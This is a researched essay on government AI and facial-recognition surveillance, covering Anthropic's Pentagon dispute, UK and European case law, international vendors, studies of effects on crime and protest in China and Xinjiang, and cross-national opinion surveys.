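Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, argues that the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. Even if Anthropic wins, it might not regain its military business, because the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified AI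 work to other systems by September (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*), and Lin never required the Pentagon to keep using Claude.

### Should a supplier set the limits?

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". The underlying argument is better than the rhetoric. Voters can remove a president and courts can overrule a defence secretary, but nobody elected Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. By this argument, a supplier should not decide how the army uses its products, just as a truck maker does not choose where the army drives its trucks.

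The government also feared that a model would fail in the middle of an operation. One Pentagon official claimed that Anthropic had proposed, at a meeting in December 2025, that the military call the company in real time when it needed an exception. The appeals court majority in Washington took this kind of risk seriously and wrote of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic could not shut down a model it had already delivered, but the military would still have depended on the company for each new version. In June a presidential memo required suppliers to get government approval before disabling, degrading or modifying a model that the armed forces rely on.

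These are good reasons for the Pentagon to choose another supplier, which nobody in the case disputes it may do, but weaker reasons for treating the company as a saboteur. The argument that elected officials should set the limits is strongest when they have set some. Congress has set no limits on purchased data, so "all lawful uses" decided the question in the government's favour without a vote.

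Anthropic's restriction was a weak safeguard. It depended on one company's willingness to lose a large customer, and the customer had found a replacement by that evening. Constantin points out that a European company would also have to rely on its contract, because the AI Act excludes national-security uses.

### Britain: more vans and a promised law

British police scanned about 4.7 million faces with live facial recognition in 2024, more than twice as many as the year before. The government paid for ten more vans equipped with the technology in 2025, and in January 2026 it announced a plan to have fifty, available to every force in England and Wales. Ministers present the vans as a cheap way to find wanted people, including sex offenders who have broken the conditions of their release.

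No Act of Parliament deals specifically with live face recognition. The police rely on their general common-law powers, within limits set by data-protection, human-rights and equality law. Ed Bridges, a civil-liberties campaigner from Cardiff, challenged this arrangement in court after South Wales Police cameras probably scanned him twice, while he was shopping in 2017 and at a protest outside an arms fair in 2018.

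The Court of Appeal ruled in Bridges's favour in August 2020, but on fairly narrow grounds. The force's policies left individual officers too much choice over whom to put on a watchlist and where to use live facial recognition. The force had also assessed the effects on privacy inadequately and had not done enough to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. The judges did not object to the technology itself. They agreed with the lower court that its use on those two occasions had been proportionate, because the effect on Bridges was slight and the system had deleted his data almost at once.

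Police therefore needed better paperwork and testing more than they needed Parliament's permission. South Wales Police resumed its deployments after revising its policies, and the College of Policing issued national guidance. Campaigners complained that the police were still largely writing their own rules. In December 2025 the Home Office opened a consultation on a dedicated law, and ministers promised to legislate. The proposals included a single oversight body and rules that could also cover software that infers emotions or behaviour. Until Parliament passes such a law, police will continue to rely on guidance for questions that the EU settles by statute, such as which crimes justify a live search.

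Britain has much more detailed laws on intercepting communications. In bulk interception, an intelligence agency collects traffic from the cables that carry phone and internet data, then searches it for items of interest. This is mass surveillance, since nearly everyone whose messages pass through the cables is innocent. Campaigners challenged Britain's use of bulk interception before the European Court of Human Rights after Edward Snowden's leaks.

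In *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2021), the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights held that states may use bulk interception to identify threats to national security if they have safeguards at every stage. An independent body must authorise the operation before it starts, and others must supervise it and review it afterwards. Britain's old system failed this test, partly because a minister approved the warrants alone. Parliament had already passed the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, which requires a judicial commissioner to approve a minister's decision to issue a warrant.

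The European Court of Human Rights has accepted mass collection of communications in principle. Its judges reasoned that an agency cannot name a terrorist it hasn't yet discovered. Five of the seventeen judges wanted stronger privacy protections on at least one point. One of them, Paulo Pinto de Albuquerque, wrote that the judgment had opened the gates for an electronic "Big Brother" in Europe.

### India, Russia and Uganda

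Delhi's police began using face recognition in 2018 to trace missing children, after a case in the city's High Court. In March 2020 the home minister, Amit Shah, told parliament that the software had also helped identify more than 1,100 people who took part in deadly riots in the city, using pictures from driving licences and voter records. Both purposes are serious, but parliament had not voted on the new use, and police were identifying suspects from records that residents had provided in order to drive or vote.

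Indian law limits surveillance more in principle than in detail. In 2017 the Supreme Court recognised privacy as a fundamental right, which the state may restrict only through a law that has a legitimate aim and uses proportionate means. But the Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 lets the central government exempt any state body from its rules on grounds that include security and public order. People who object to police face recognition may have to go to court, as S. Q. Masood, an activist in Hyderabad, did after police stopped him during a lockdown in 2021 and photographed his face.

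Moscow's authorities have justified their camera network as a way to catch criminals and, during the pandemic, people who broke quarantine. In August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a jailed protester. Police found pictures of him on the messaging service Telegram, identified him and arrested him in the metro a week later. A court fined him 20,000 roubles (then nearly $300) for failing to notify the authorities of a one-man demonstration.

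Glukhin took the case to the European Court of Human Rights, which ruled in his favour in July 2023. He could not prove that the police had used face recognition, since Russian law did not require them to record its use. The court inferred that they had used it from the speed of the arrest and the government's failure to deny it. The judges found that Russian law set no limits on when police could use the technology or whom they could search for. They held that live recognition needs the highest level of justification, and that using it against a peaceful protester was incompatible with a democratic society governed by the rule of law.

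Russia left the European human-rights convention in September 2022 and no longer carries out the court's judgments, so *Glukhin* matters more in the countries that remain, including Britain and Hungary. The ruling would be a serious obstacle to a government that used face recognition against people for attending a peaceful march, though it didn't ban the technology.

In Uganda, President Yoweri Museveni ordered street cameras after a series of murders, including that of a senior police officer in 2017. The Chinese company Huawei supplied the system, at a reported cost of $126 million. Security forces killed dozens of people during protests over the arrest of the opposition candidate Bobi Wine in November 2020, and the police said the cameras had helped them track down suspects. Ugandan law requires a judge's warrant to intercept communications. The country's 2019 data-protection law covers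 public bodies but lets them collect personal data without consent for national security or to investigate crime, so street cameras face much weaker legal limits than phone taps.

### Who sells surveillance, and who asks for it?

The political scientist Steven Feldstein made the first broad count of buyers and sellers in *The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance* (2019), for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. He found AI surveillance in at least 75 of 176 countries, and face recognition in 64. Chinese companies supplied 63 countries (Huawei alone supplied at least 50), and American companies supplied 32. His 2022 update found AI surveillance in 97 of 179 countries.

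Feldstein found that 51% of advanced liberal democracies used AI surveillance systems in 2019, compared with 37% of closed autocracies. This does not show that democracies watch their people more, because he counted only whether a country had the technology. A country with a single airport project could count the same as one with a nationwide police network. Rich democracies can also afford more equipment, and their journalists can report on it.

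*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), by the economist Martin Beraja and colleagues, examines 1,636 deals for AI technology with buyers in 136 countries. Chinese companies had 201 deals involving face recognition, and American companies had 128. Autocracies and weak democracies were more likely to import face recognition from China, especially in years when they faced political unrest. The researchers found no such pattern for American face recognition or for China's exports of other advanced technologies.

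The timing suggests that buyer demand drove the purchases. A government facing protests has a reason to buy cameras that month, whereas a Chinese plan to spread authoritarian methods would not need to wait for a crisis in each country. But sellers might also respond to unrest by calling the interior ministry as soon as protests begin. The study also does not show what each government meant to do with the equipment, since unrest may bring ordinary crime that the cameras could be meant to address.

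Chinese suppliers actively promote their systems abroad, and Chinese state banks have lent governments money to buy them. These loans make a large network affordable to a poor country but tie it to one supplier for maintenance. China's police also train foreign officers. At a forum in Lianyungang in September 2024, the public security minister, Wang Xiaohong, said that China had trained 2,700 foreign officers in the past year and would train 3,000 more in the next. Officers who learn on Chinese equipment may well ask for it when they get home.

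Buyers can still choose among suppliers from several countries. In 2021 Uganda, already a Huawei customer, hired a Russian company to build a network that would track every vehicle through digital number plates. Much of the British police's live facial recognition has run on software from the Japanese company NEC, and the Corsight product that the National Physical Laboratory tested is Israeli. Israel's NSO Group became notorious for Pegasus, which takes over a target's phone. Pegasus is a tool for targeted rather than mass surveillance, and governments have used it against journalists and opposition politicians as well as criminals.

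Western companies also helped equip China. An Associated Press investigation in 2025 found that American firms, including IBM, played a large part in designing and building China's early police surveillance systems. Amnesty International reported in 2020 that the French company Morpho, now part of Idemia, had supplied face recognition to the Shanghai police, and that the Swedish company Axis had supplied cameras for Chinese public-surveillance projects. The AI Act's ban on live recognition covers only the use of such a system, so it would not prevent a sale like Morpho's today, though export controls might.

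## What does the evidence show about crime and about repression?

Governments say these systems reduce crime, and critics say the same equipment helps police suppress dissent. Testing either claim requires an estimate of what would have happened without the equipment, which police forces rarely try to make. The largest body of evidence on crime concerns ordinary cameras, and the most careful study of protest comes from economists who examined Chinese government contracts.

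### Cameras, car parks and violence

*CCTV surveillance for crime prevention* (Piza, Welsh and colleagues, 2019) combined 76 evaluations of closed-circuit television from 40 years of research. These evaluations compared crime before and after cameras were installed, in the areas the cameras covered and in similar areas without them. On average, crime fell by about 13% in the areas with cameras relative to those without.

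The effect of the cameras varied a great deal by place. Crime fell by 37% in car parks and 12% in residential areas, but did not change significantly in city centres or on public transport. Vehicle crime, other property crime and drug offences fell, but violence did not fall significantly. This may be because a car thief can wait for a better opportunity, while people in a drunken fight probably aren't thinking about cameras.

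The main weakness of this research is that police don't choose camera sites at random. They often install cameras after a bad year for crime, and crime tends to fall after such a year anyway. The International Initiative for Impact Evaluation, which grades research reviews, has low confidence in this review.

Few of these schemes used AI. But *CCTV surveillance for crime prevention* found larger effects where staff actively watched the screens than where cameras only recorded. Software can watch every screen at once, so AI might increase the effect, but this hasn't been tested.

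### Face recognition in American cities

*Police facial recognition applications and violent crime control in U.S. cities* is the most direct test of face recognition, covering 268 cities from 1997 to 2020. Cities adopted the technology in different years, so the researchers could compare crime trends in cities that had it with trends in those that did not yet have it. They linked adoption to lower rates of homicide and other serious violence, with larger reductions in cities that adopted early.

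This evidence is encouraging, but cities choose when to buy. A police department that gets new software may also hire more detectives from the same budget, which makes the two effects hard to separate. Departments that own the software may also rarely use it. Detroit's police used face recognition nine times in 2025, down 91% from 2023, after a legal settlement tightened the rules, according to BridgeDetroit. The department has no figures on how often a search led to an arrest or conviction. Homicides in Detroit fell from 252 in 2023 to 203 in 2024, while the police were using the software much less.

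In a thesis on Chicago, Gao found that vehicle theft was lower after police adopted face recognition in 2013, but found no link between the technology and homicide or assault. These figures cover only one city, so they are weak evidence either way.

### A thousand arrests in London

The Metropolitan Police scanned about 3.5 million faces in London in 2025 and made 1,010 arrests, according to the local news site SE Londoner. About 46% of alerts led to an arrest, which implies some 2,200 alerts. Only 12 were false, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition*. That is about one false alert per 290,000 faces, far below the limit of 1 in 1,000 that national guidance suggests. The figure excludes misses because nobody knows how many people on the watchlist walked past undetected.

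Nearly 1,200 alerts were therefore correct but did not lead to an arrest. Big Brother Watch's *The Met Police’s use of live facial recognition branded “chilling” by campaigners* similarly says that most of the people flagged in an earlier set of figures were not wanted for arrest. Some people are on the watchlist because a court has put them under conditions, and officers stop them to check that they are complying. At the 2025 Notting Hill Carnival, police stopped 30 registered sex offenders and found three in breach of their conditions, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025).

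The number of arrests depends heavily on where the cameras are and whom police are looking for. The Met fixed cameras to lampposts in Croydon, south London, for six months (Metropolitan Police, *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot*). *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reports that a separate trial by railway police cost £320,000.

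| Operation | Faces scanned | False alerts | Arrests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Met, all of 2025 | about 3.5 million | 12 | 1,010 |
| Croydon, October 2025 to March 2026 | over 470,000 | 1 | 173 |
| Railway trial | over 500,000 | 1 | none directly |

Arrests do not show that crime has fallen. Suppose a camera finds a man who missed a court date for shoplifting. If officers would have caught him at home a week later, the camera has saved them some work and prevented at most a week of thefts. If he would have stayed free for years, it may have prevented many more. Both cases count as one arrest, and the count also leaves out what the officers standing beside the camera could have done elsewhere.

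The Met reports that crime in Croydon fell by 10.5% compared with the same months a year earlier, and that offences in the category of violence against women and girls fell by 21%. Police arrested 173 people, one for every 35 minutes the cameras were operating, so the cameras ran for only about 100 hours in six months. They could still have made a difference if the people arrested had been responsible for a lot of local crime, and 61% of the offences behind the arrests took place in Croydon. However, the Met gave no figures for a similar high street without cameras, so nobody can tell how much crime would have fallen anyway.

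The same problem affects a larger claim in Biometric Update's *London police says facial recognition contributed to murder rate drop*, because homicide was also falling across England and Wales. The Met could test its claim by randomly choosing which of several similar high streets get the cameras first.

### Huawei's safe cities

Huawei has made much bolder claims for its "Safe City" system in Kenya, which connected cameras in Nairobi and Mombasa to police command centres. It said crime fell by 46% between 2014 and 2015 in areas with the system, and attributed the figure to the Kenyan police's annual report. But Gibson (2016), in *Counting the economic benefit of safe cities*, reported a Huawei executive as saying that crime in Nairobi had fallen by as much as 60% in a year, while Engineering News' *Safe city systems to support smart city development in Africa* gave the same executive's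 figure as about 46%.

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, compared Huawei's claim with police statistics. According to BloombergQuint's *Huawei’s Claims That It Makes Cities Safer Mostly Look Like Hype*, CSIS found that reported crime rose slightly in Mombasa in 2015 and fell in Nairobi by far less than Huawei had said. By 2017, Nairobi's crime rate was higher than before the system began. The city recorded 7,434 crimes that year, according to the Africa-China Reporting Project.

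Huawei's figure covers only the areas with the system, so it could be correct even if crime hardly changed in the city as a whole. In that case, some of the crime may have moved a few streets away. People may also report more crimes when the police respond faster, so the increase in 2017 doesn't prove that the system failed. CSIS's *Watching Huawei's "Safe Cities"* concludes that the benefits are hard to verify and in some cases look "grossly exaggerated". One Huawei presentation credited the system with a 15% fall in violent crime but identified the place only as "XX Safe City".

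### Accuracy for different groups

In 2019, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested 189 face-recognition algorithms from companies around the world. Many made 10 to 100 times as many false matches for Black and Asian faces as for white ones. This result comes from one-to-one matching, which checks whether two photographs show the same person, though people often cite it against live cameras, which compare each face with many others. Some of the most accurate one-to-many algorithms showed no detectable difference in false matches between groups. Several algorithms from Asian developers had no large gap between Asian and white faces, which suggests that training photographs were part of the cause.

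The software has improved since then. By 2025, the best products in NIST's continuing tests failed to find the right person in well under 1% of searches through 12 million good-quality photographs, although many products still had large gaps in error rates between groups. These tests mostly use posed pictures, so the results are a poor guide to how well the software identifies a half-hidden face in a crowd.

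Britain's National Physical Laboratory found no significant ethnic difference in one live facial recognition product at a setting police have used, but a very large difference in the software used for retrospective searches of the national police database. At one setting, searches for people who were not in the test database returned a false match for 0.04% of white people, 4.0% of Asian people and 5.5% of Black people, including 9.9% of Black women. The Home Office published these results in December 2025 and said it had bought replacement software.

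Police chiefs had already tried to reduce the problem by raising the match threshold. According to documents obtained by the *Guardian*, the share of searches that produced a possible match then fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained about losing leads, and the chiefs reversed the decision.

In London, eight of the ten people who set off false alerts in the year to September 2025 were Black. The Met considers the sample too small to be significant, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. Whether that is right depends on what share of the people who walked past the cameras were Black. If half were, chance alone would make eight or more of the ten Black about once in 18 times, and if 30% were, about once in 600.

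Accurate software can also lead to unequal policing, because officers decide who goes on the watchlist and where to put the cameras. *Facial recognition systems in policing and racial disparities in arrests* compared 1,136 American cities in 2016. Where police used face recognition, arrest rates were higher for Black people and lower for white people than otherwise expected. The study of 268 cities found no increase in racial disparity. It covered only arrests for violent offences, but it followed cities over many years. The larger study used a single year of data, so it could less easily rule out differences that existed before the police bought the software.

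### What Chinese police bought after protests

The most detailed statistical study of repression is *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023). The economists collected nearly three million Chinese government contracts from 2013 to 2019 and identified 28,023 in which public-security bodies bought from face-recognition companies. They measured unrest using a database that extracts events from news reports, which gave them 9,267 episodes between 2014 and 2020, including protests, public demands and threats such as boycotts.

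The researchers first tested whether unrest leads the police to buy AI. They tracked each prefecture, a level of local government below the province, quarter by quarter. When unrest rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much it usually varies), purchases in the next quarter rose by about 0.2 of a standard deviation. Purchases were only slightly higher before the unrest, so the police seem to have been reacting to it.

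Something else could have caused both the unrest and the purchases, such as a factory boom that made workers restless and filled the local treasury. To address this, the researchers predicted local unrest from the weather on days when there was unrest elsewhere in China. A thunderstorm can keep people off the streets, but it has no obvious connection with police contracts. They then used only the predicted unrest to estimate the effect on purchases, which was still there and larger, at 0.35 to 0.38.

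It is harder to find out whether the purchases work. The police buy most where unrest is common, so a simple comparison could make it look as though AI causes protests. To avoid this problem, Beraja and colleagues looked at weather that favours protest, and found that it led to less unrest in places where the police had already bought more AI. An extra standard deviation of past purchases reduced the effect of such weather by about a quarter, so if good weather would normally add eight incidents, it would add six. AI and high-resolution cameras together reduced the effect by about half, while cameras alone made no clear difference.

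Two checks support the idea that police AI was responsible. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no similar effect, and neither did a history of unrest. The police also hired fewer people in the year after buying AI, and more of the new recruits worked at desks. This fits the claim that software can replace some of the staff that surveillance used to require.

The result is still less certain than the one about purchases. The amount of AI a prefecture owns is not close to random in the way the weather is. In two of the four versions of the main test, the effect is significant only at the lenient 10% level. A contract does not show how the police used the software. News reports also miss many protests, though the researchers found similar patterns for more and less sensitive kinds of unrest. The study also does not show whether people gave up protesting or were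 in custody.

Even if the estimate is exactly right, a reduction of a quarter falls far short of the permanent security that the lock-in argument describes. The researchers do not think China's stability depends mainly on AI. The paper's title refers to a cycle in which repression also helps the AI industry. Within two years of winning a police contract in a place with recent unrest, a company had produced about ten more software products, many for commercial customers.

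### Arrests and silence

Surveillance may also change how a government treats people who never protest. The political scientist Xu Xu, in *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (2021), argues that a dictator who cannot identify his opponents has to keep the whole population fairly content, for example by paying for schools and clinics. Once he can identify them, he can arrest a few people and spend less on everyone else.

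Xu tested this with the Golden Shield Project, a national programme that digitised and linked Chinese police records. In counties the programme had reached, governments spent more on public security and provided fewer public goods, and police arrested more political activists. The programme began in the early 2000s, so the study is about linked databases, not modern AI. The study's arrest figures also depend on cases that became known outside the police.

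Self-censorship is hard to measure because it doesn't appear in police records. The legal scholar Jon Penney counted visits to 48 terrorism-related Wikipedia articles before and after Edward Snowden's leaks in June 2013. Visits fell by roughly 20% to 30%, depending on the method. People may have avoided the articles because they feared the government was watching, but interest in terrorism also rises and falls with the news.

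In a 2016 experiment, the communication researcher Elizabeth Stoycheff showed 255 Americans a Facebook post about air strikes, after reminding some of them that the government monitors the internet. The reminder made people who considered surveillance justified less willing to express an opinion they thought was unpopular, but it did not have the same effect on people who considered surveillance unjustified. The study measured what people said they would do, in a country where the likely penalty for a Facebook comment was small.

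Neither study involved face recognition, and the evidence on street cameras comes mostly from interviews. Activists in Uganda and Zimbabwe have told researchers that surveillance made them avoid meetings and distrust colleagues. These interviews show how fear changes people's behavior, but not how common it is. The threat of identification can also fail to keep people away, as the record crowd at Budapest Pride showed.

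### Xinjiang: the platform and the camps

During one of the largest mass detention campaigns in recent decades, police in Xinjiang used the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, a system that combines personal records. Human Rights Watch examined the platform's mobile app for its 2019 report *China's Algorithms of Repression*. Officers used the app to enter details such as a person's blood type, height and car colour. The platform could combine these with its other data and send officers to investigate anything it flagged as unusual.

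Much of what the app flagged was legal. It listed 36 types of people for special attention, including those who avoided their neighbours or rarely used the front door. It also classed 51 internet tools as suspicious, including WhatsApp. Police could visit a man because he used more electricity than expected, perhaps after buying a welding machine.

According to a leaked police bulletin, in one week of June 2017 the platform produced the names of 24,412 "suspicious" people in four prefectures of southern Xinjiang. Officials sent 15,683 of them to "education and training" and placed another 706 in criminal detention. It is very unlikely that 24,000 people in this area were planning attacks, but so many false alerts did not hinder a campaign that aimed to detain people on a huge scale.

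The UN human rights office's assessment, published on 31 August 2022, drew on Chinese laws and official documents, satellite images and interviews with 40 people, 26 of whom had been held or had worked in detention facilities. It found serious human rights violations and concluded that the arbitrary and discriminatory detention of Uyghurs and other mostly Muslim groups may amount to crimes against humanity. Forty interviews are too few to estimate how many people were detained, and outside estimates run to a million or more. The interviews are stronger evidence of how officials treated detainees, because the accounts agreed with one another and with the documents.

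China rejected the assessment as disinformation. In a reply published with the report, it described the campaign as a lawful response to terrorism and the facilities as vocational training centres whose students had all graduated by the end of 2019. It also pointed out that there had been no terrorist attack in Xinjiang since December 2016.

There were real attacks before 2016, including one that killed 39 people at a market in Ürümqi in May 2014. But the quiet since 2016 does not show that the platform found terrorists, because the police detained a large part of the young male population in some districts, along with many women and older people. It also can't justify detaining people who had done nothing violent.

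Communist Party leaders ordered this campaign, and officials built the camps, ran checkpoints and stayed in people's homes to question them. In the year from August 2016, Xinjiang advertised about 100,000 security jobs, so surveillance technology came with far more police there. A leaked list from Karakax county gives reasons for detaining several hundred people. The most common was having too many children, which local officials could have found in family records. The platform made it easier to combine such records and gave officers a steady supply of names. Without it, the campaign would probably have been slower and less thorough, but mass detention could still have happened.

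### Can one system do both?

Good evidence shows that ordinary cameras modestly reduce some property crime, and that a carefully run live facial recognition system can find wanted people with few false alerts. Claims that live recognition has lowered London's overall crime rate are unproven, and the Huawei figures deserve little trust. The evidence that police AI helps suppress protest in China is fairly strong for such a secret subject, although much of it comes from one study. Documents directly connect a police data platform in Xinjiang to mass detention.

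None of these studies measured crime and repression in the same place. But one system can very probably be used both to fight crime and to repress dissent, because finding a protester in a crowd is the same technical task as finding a robber, using a different photograph. Moscow's police have used one camera network for both.

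## Is the disagreement about values, facts or political interest?

People can disagree about the same camera network for at least three reasons. They may rank safety and privacy differently. They may rank them the same way but expect different effects, with one person expecting the cameras to help catch robbers and another expecting them to help arrest protesters. They may also disagree about whether the people who control the cameras will behave well. Public opinion may matter little, however, because rulers gain from surveillance whatever their citizens value.

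Each explanation makes a prediction that researchers can check:

| Source of disagreement | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Values | Attitudes differ between countries, and still differ once people know the same facts |
| Facts | New information changes people's minds, in the same direction everywhere |
| Trust | People accept a tool in one institution's hands and reject it in another's |
| Interest | Governments adopt the tools that help them, whether or not the public approves |

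Some evidence supports each explanation. But values explain less than the contrast between European and Chinese law suggests, because ordinary people in the two places disagree much less than their governments do.

### One survey, four countries

Kostka, Steinacker and Meckel (2021), in *Between security and convenience*, surveyed 6,633 people in China, Germany, Britain and the United States in August and September 2019. They recruited people through apps and mobile websites, so their samples resemble each country's internet users, not its whole population. These are the answers of the 6,099 who had already heard of face recognition:

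| | China | Britain | United States | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept face recognition in general | 67% | 50% | 48% | 38% |
| Oppose it in general | 9% | 22% | 25% | 31% |
| Accept government use | 51% | 42% | 37% | 38% |
| Support surveillance by their government | 52% | 47% | 38% | 40% |
| Accept the central government as provider | 60% | 47% | 35% | 37% |
| Accept private companies as provider | 17% | 20% | 30% | 15% |

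The most and least accepting countries are 14 points apart on government use, compared with a 29-point gap between China and Germany in the top row, which looks like a difference in values. On government surveillance in general, the Chinese were only five points ahead of the British.

Privacy mattered to the Chinese respondents too. In all four countries, including China, people who expected face recognition to violate privacy were less likely to accept it.

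The last two rows fit the trust explanation better. Chinese respondents were more than three times as likely to accept a central government provider as a private one, while Americans accepted the two at nearly the same rate. Trust also varies within a country. In an American survey that Kostka and colleagues cite, about 60% of white respondents trusted the police to use face recognition responsibly, but only 43% of Black respondents did. Both groups live under the same constitution, so the gap probably has more to do with their experiences with the police than with different ideas of privacy.

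A history of state surveillance seems to matter less than one might expect. In the former East Germany, where the Stasi opened people's mail, 40% of respondents accepted face recognition, compared with 37% in the west. Easterners show no sign of being more hostile to it, but the eastern sample had only 172 people, some of them too young to remember the Stasi, so the difference is not evidence that they are more accepting.

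A newer survey supports the same conclusion. In January 2026, Jungherr and two colleagues asked 9,000 people in nine countries how appropriate they found six police uses of AI, including live face recognition (*International Public Opinion on Government Use of Data-Driven Capabilities*, 2026). Support was higher among people who expected AI to benefit society, trusted the police or feared crime. Jungherr concludes that views of police AI are "not just privacy attitudes in disguise". Germans were less enthusiastic than people elsewhere but were still broadly permissive about many state uses of AI.

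### What happens when people learn more

If people approve of surveillance because they don't know how the state uses it, telling them should reduce their support. *Information Control and Public Support for Social Credit Systems in China* (Xu, Kostka and Cao, 2022) describes a 2019 test of this on 750 students in three Chinese regions. One group read that the social credit system could punish a drunk driver who had caused an accident. A second group read that it could punish a citizen who had criticised the government. A third group read both, and a control group read neither.

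Average support for the social credit system was 7.5 out of 10. Learning about the repressive use lowered it by 12%, to about 6.6, according to *Information Control and Public Support for China's Social Credit System*, a summary from SCCEI, a Stanford research centre. Learning about the drunk driver did not raise support, perhaps because the students had heard that argument many times. Of the 646 state-media reports on social credit that the researchers read, 2.8% were negative, and only one contained even a sentence about possible political repression. Learning about the repressive use lowered support more among students who got their information only from state media.

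Some of the approval therefore came from not knowing. But a score of 6.6 out of 10 still indicates approval. The respondents were students at elite universities, who may have felt that the system was unlikely to punish people like them.

Later experiments suggest that this sense of distance matters. In *Knowing Is Disturbing*, Guo and Kostka gave 4,507 people in China stories about a fictional Xiao Zhang. In some versions, cameras recorded Xiao Zhang in public like everyone else, while in others the authorities recorded Xiao Zhang's own payments, travel and chats. The personal version reduced support more. One interviewee saw no difference between being watched by cameras and by strangers in the street, but another was disgusted to learn that the messaging service WeChat monitored private conversations.

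Chen and Zhan (2025), in *When Does Surveillance Trigger Resistance?*, asked 2,133 Chinese internet users about four kinds of surveillance on a scale from 1 (strongly oppose) to 4 (strongly support). Cameras in public places scored about 3.35 and cameras in housing estates 3.30. Tracking phone locations scored 2.7, and analysing what people did on their phones scored 2.2, below the scale's midpoint of 2.5. Some respondents first read that the state was collecting everyone's data, and that officials had used pandemic health codes to stop people withdrawing money from their banks and cameras to monitor property owners who campaigned for their rights. Reading this lowered support by about 0.1 for public cameras and 0.3 for location tracking.

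Majority support for street cameras in China therefore doesn't show that people would also accept having their private messages read. Cameras may also be easier to accept than surveillance in person. Xu (2023), in *The Unintrusive Nature of Digital Surveillance and Its Social Consequences*, argues from an experiment with Chinese students that digital surveillance offends people less because nobody physically intrudes on their private lives. On this account, people tolerate the system partly because they seldom notice it.

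*Authoritarian Surveillance and Public Support for Digital Governance Solutions* (Karpa and Rochlitz, 2024) provides the best test of whether any of this is peculiar to China. The researchers asked people about a state platform that would make dealing with officials easier but also combine citizens' data with camera footage to punish people who broke the law. In Russia, 70.1% approved. Among Russians who were told that it could punish someone for joining an unauthorised protest, approval was 45.9%.

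When protest was not mentioned, approval was 74.8% in Estonia, 66.7% in Turkey, 65.9% in Germany and 45.9% in the United States. Mentioning it reduced support in all four countries, though the American drop was not statistically significant. Karpa and Rochlitz found no conclusive evidence that the type of regime made a difference. People who were satisfied with public services were more willing to support the platform, which again suggests that trust matters.

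Most people in these countries, then, support a system that catches offenders, but support it less when the offender is a protester. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that some nations simply put order first. People's answers also depend heavily on the question, since Germans who are wary of face recognition were fairly comfortable with a platform that would use camera footage against them.

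### Do people in China say what they think?

Respondents' fear could inflate all the Chinese figures. To get around this, researchers use list experiments. People in one group see three harmless statements and say how many they agree with, but not which ones. People in another group see the same three plus a sensitive one, such as "I support Comrade Xi Jinping's leadership". If the first group agrees with 1.5 statements on average and the second with 2.2, about 70% of people agree with the sensitive statement, and nobody has had to say whether they agree with it.

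Carter, Carter and Schick ran two such surveys in 2020, each with about 2,000 people, for *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?* About 94% supported Xi when asked directly, compared with between 65% and 70% under the list method. With the list method, only just over half agreed that China's system of government was the best they could think of, and nearly 40% indicated that fear kept them from protesting. The three researchers recommend that scholars stop using direct questions to measure political opinion in China.

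Other researchers are less pessimistic. In *Making the List* (2023), Nicholson and Huang found that 90.4% of respondents trusted the central government when asked directly and 76.7% by the list method, though the margin of error for the list estimate ran from 56% to 97%. They consider the trust largely genuine, partly because the same people were willing to withhold support from the removal of the presidential term limit in 2018. Only 37% backed the removal by the list method, compared with 59.6% who said so openly. *In Search of Self-Censorship* (2020) also cites experiments in which Chinese respondents did not give more politically correct answers after hearing that the Communist Party was connected with the survey.

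These studies measured support for the Party and its leaders, which is more dangerous to discuss than cameras. Carter and colleagues cite an analysis of 21 studies in which people overstated their support for authoritarian regimes by an average of 14 percentage points. The same correction would lower the share of Chinese respondents who accepted government face recognition from 51% to 37%, the same as in the United States.

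That correction is probably too large. The closest to a direct measure is from Guo and Kostka, whose respondents were 4.9% more positive about real government policy than about Xiao Zhang's fictional situation. Some of that gap may come from fear, and some from people persuading themselves to accept what they cannot change. Chinese approval of surveillance is probably real but weaker than it appears, and nobody can say by how much.

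### Why laws differ more than opinions

Public opinion cannot account for the large legal differences between some countries. Americans and Germans gave almost the same answers about government use of face recognition (37% and 38%), but German police need a specific law and a judge's permission to run a live search, while American federal agents need neither. British and Chinese respondents were five points apart on government surveillance, but a British court can rule against the police and publish its reasons.

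Jungherr argues that policy depends on a permissive public. Governments may need one, but it still leaves them several options, and political interest helps explain which they choose. Chinese police bought more face recognition after local unrest. In Europe, national governments resisted Parliament's full ban on live recognition and kept their intelligence agencies out of the AI Act.

Political interest alone does not explain why governments sometimes restrict surveillance tools they could afford. EU governments agreed to restrict their own police, San Francisco banned its departments from using face recognition, and Beijing stopped cities from using point scores to punish residents. Police and ministers in most countries want these tools, but countries differ in who can block their use and in the consequences of doing so.

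### Four arguments about being watched

People who agreed on all the facts might still disagree about what is right. An old argument for surveillance, made by both Chinese officials and British ministers, is that the state owes its people security. In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes held that people obey a ruler in return for protection, and that their duty to obey lasts only as long as the protection does. On this view, someone too frightened to walk home at night has little use for other freedoms. John Locke replied in 1689 that people would be foolish to guard against polecats and foxes by putting themselves in the power of a lion. The Xinjiang platform was supposed to provide security, but it took security away from the Uyghurs whom police detained from its lists.

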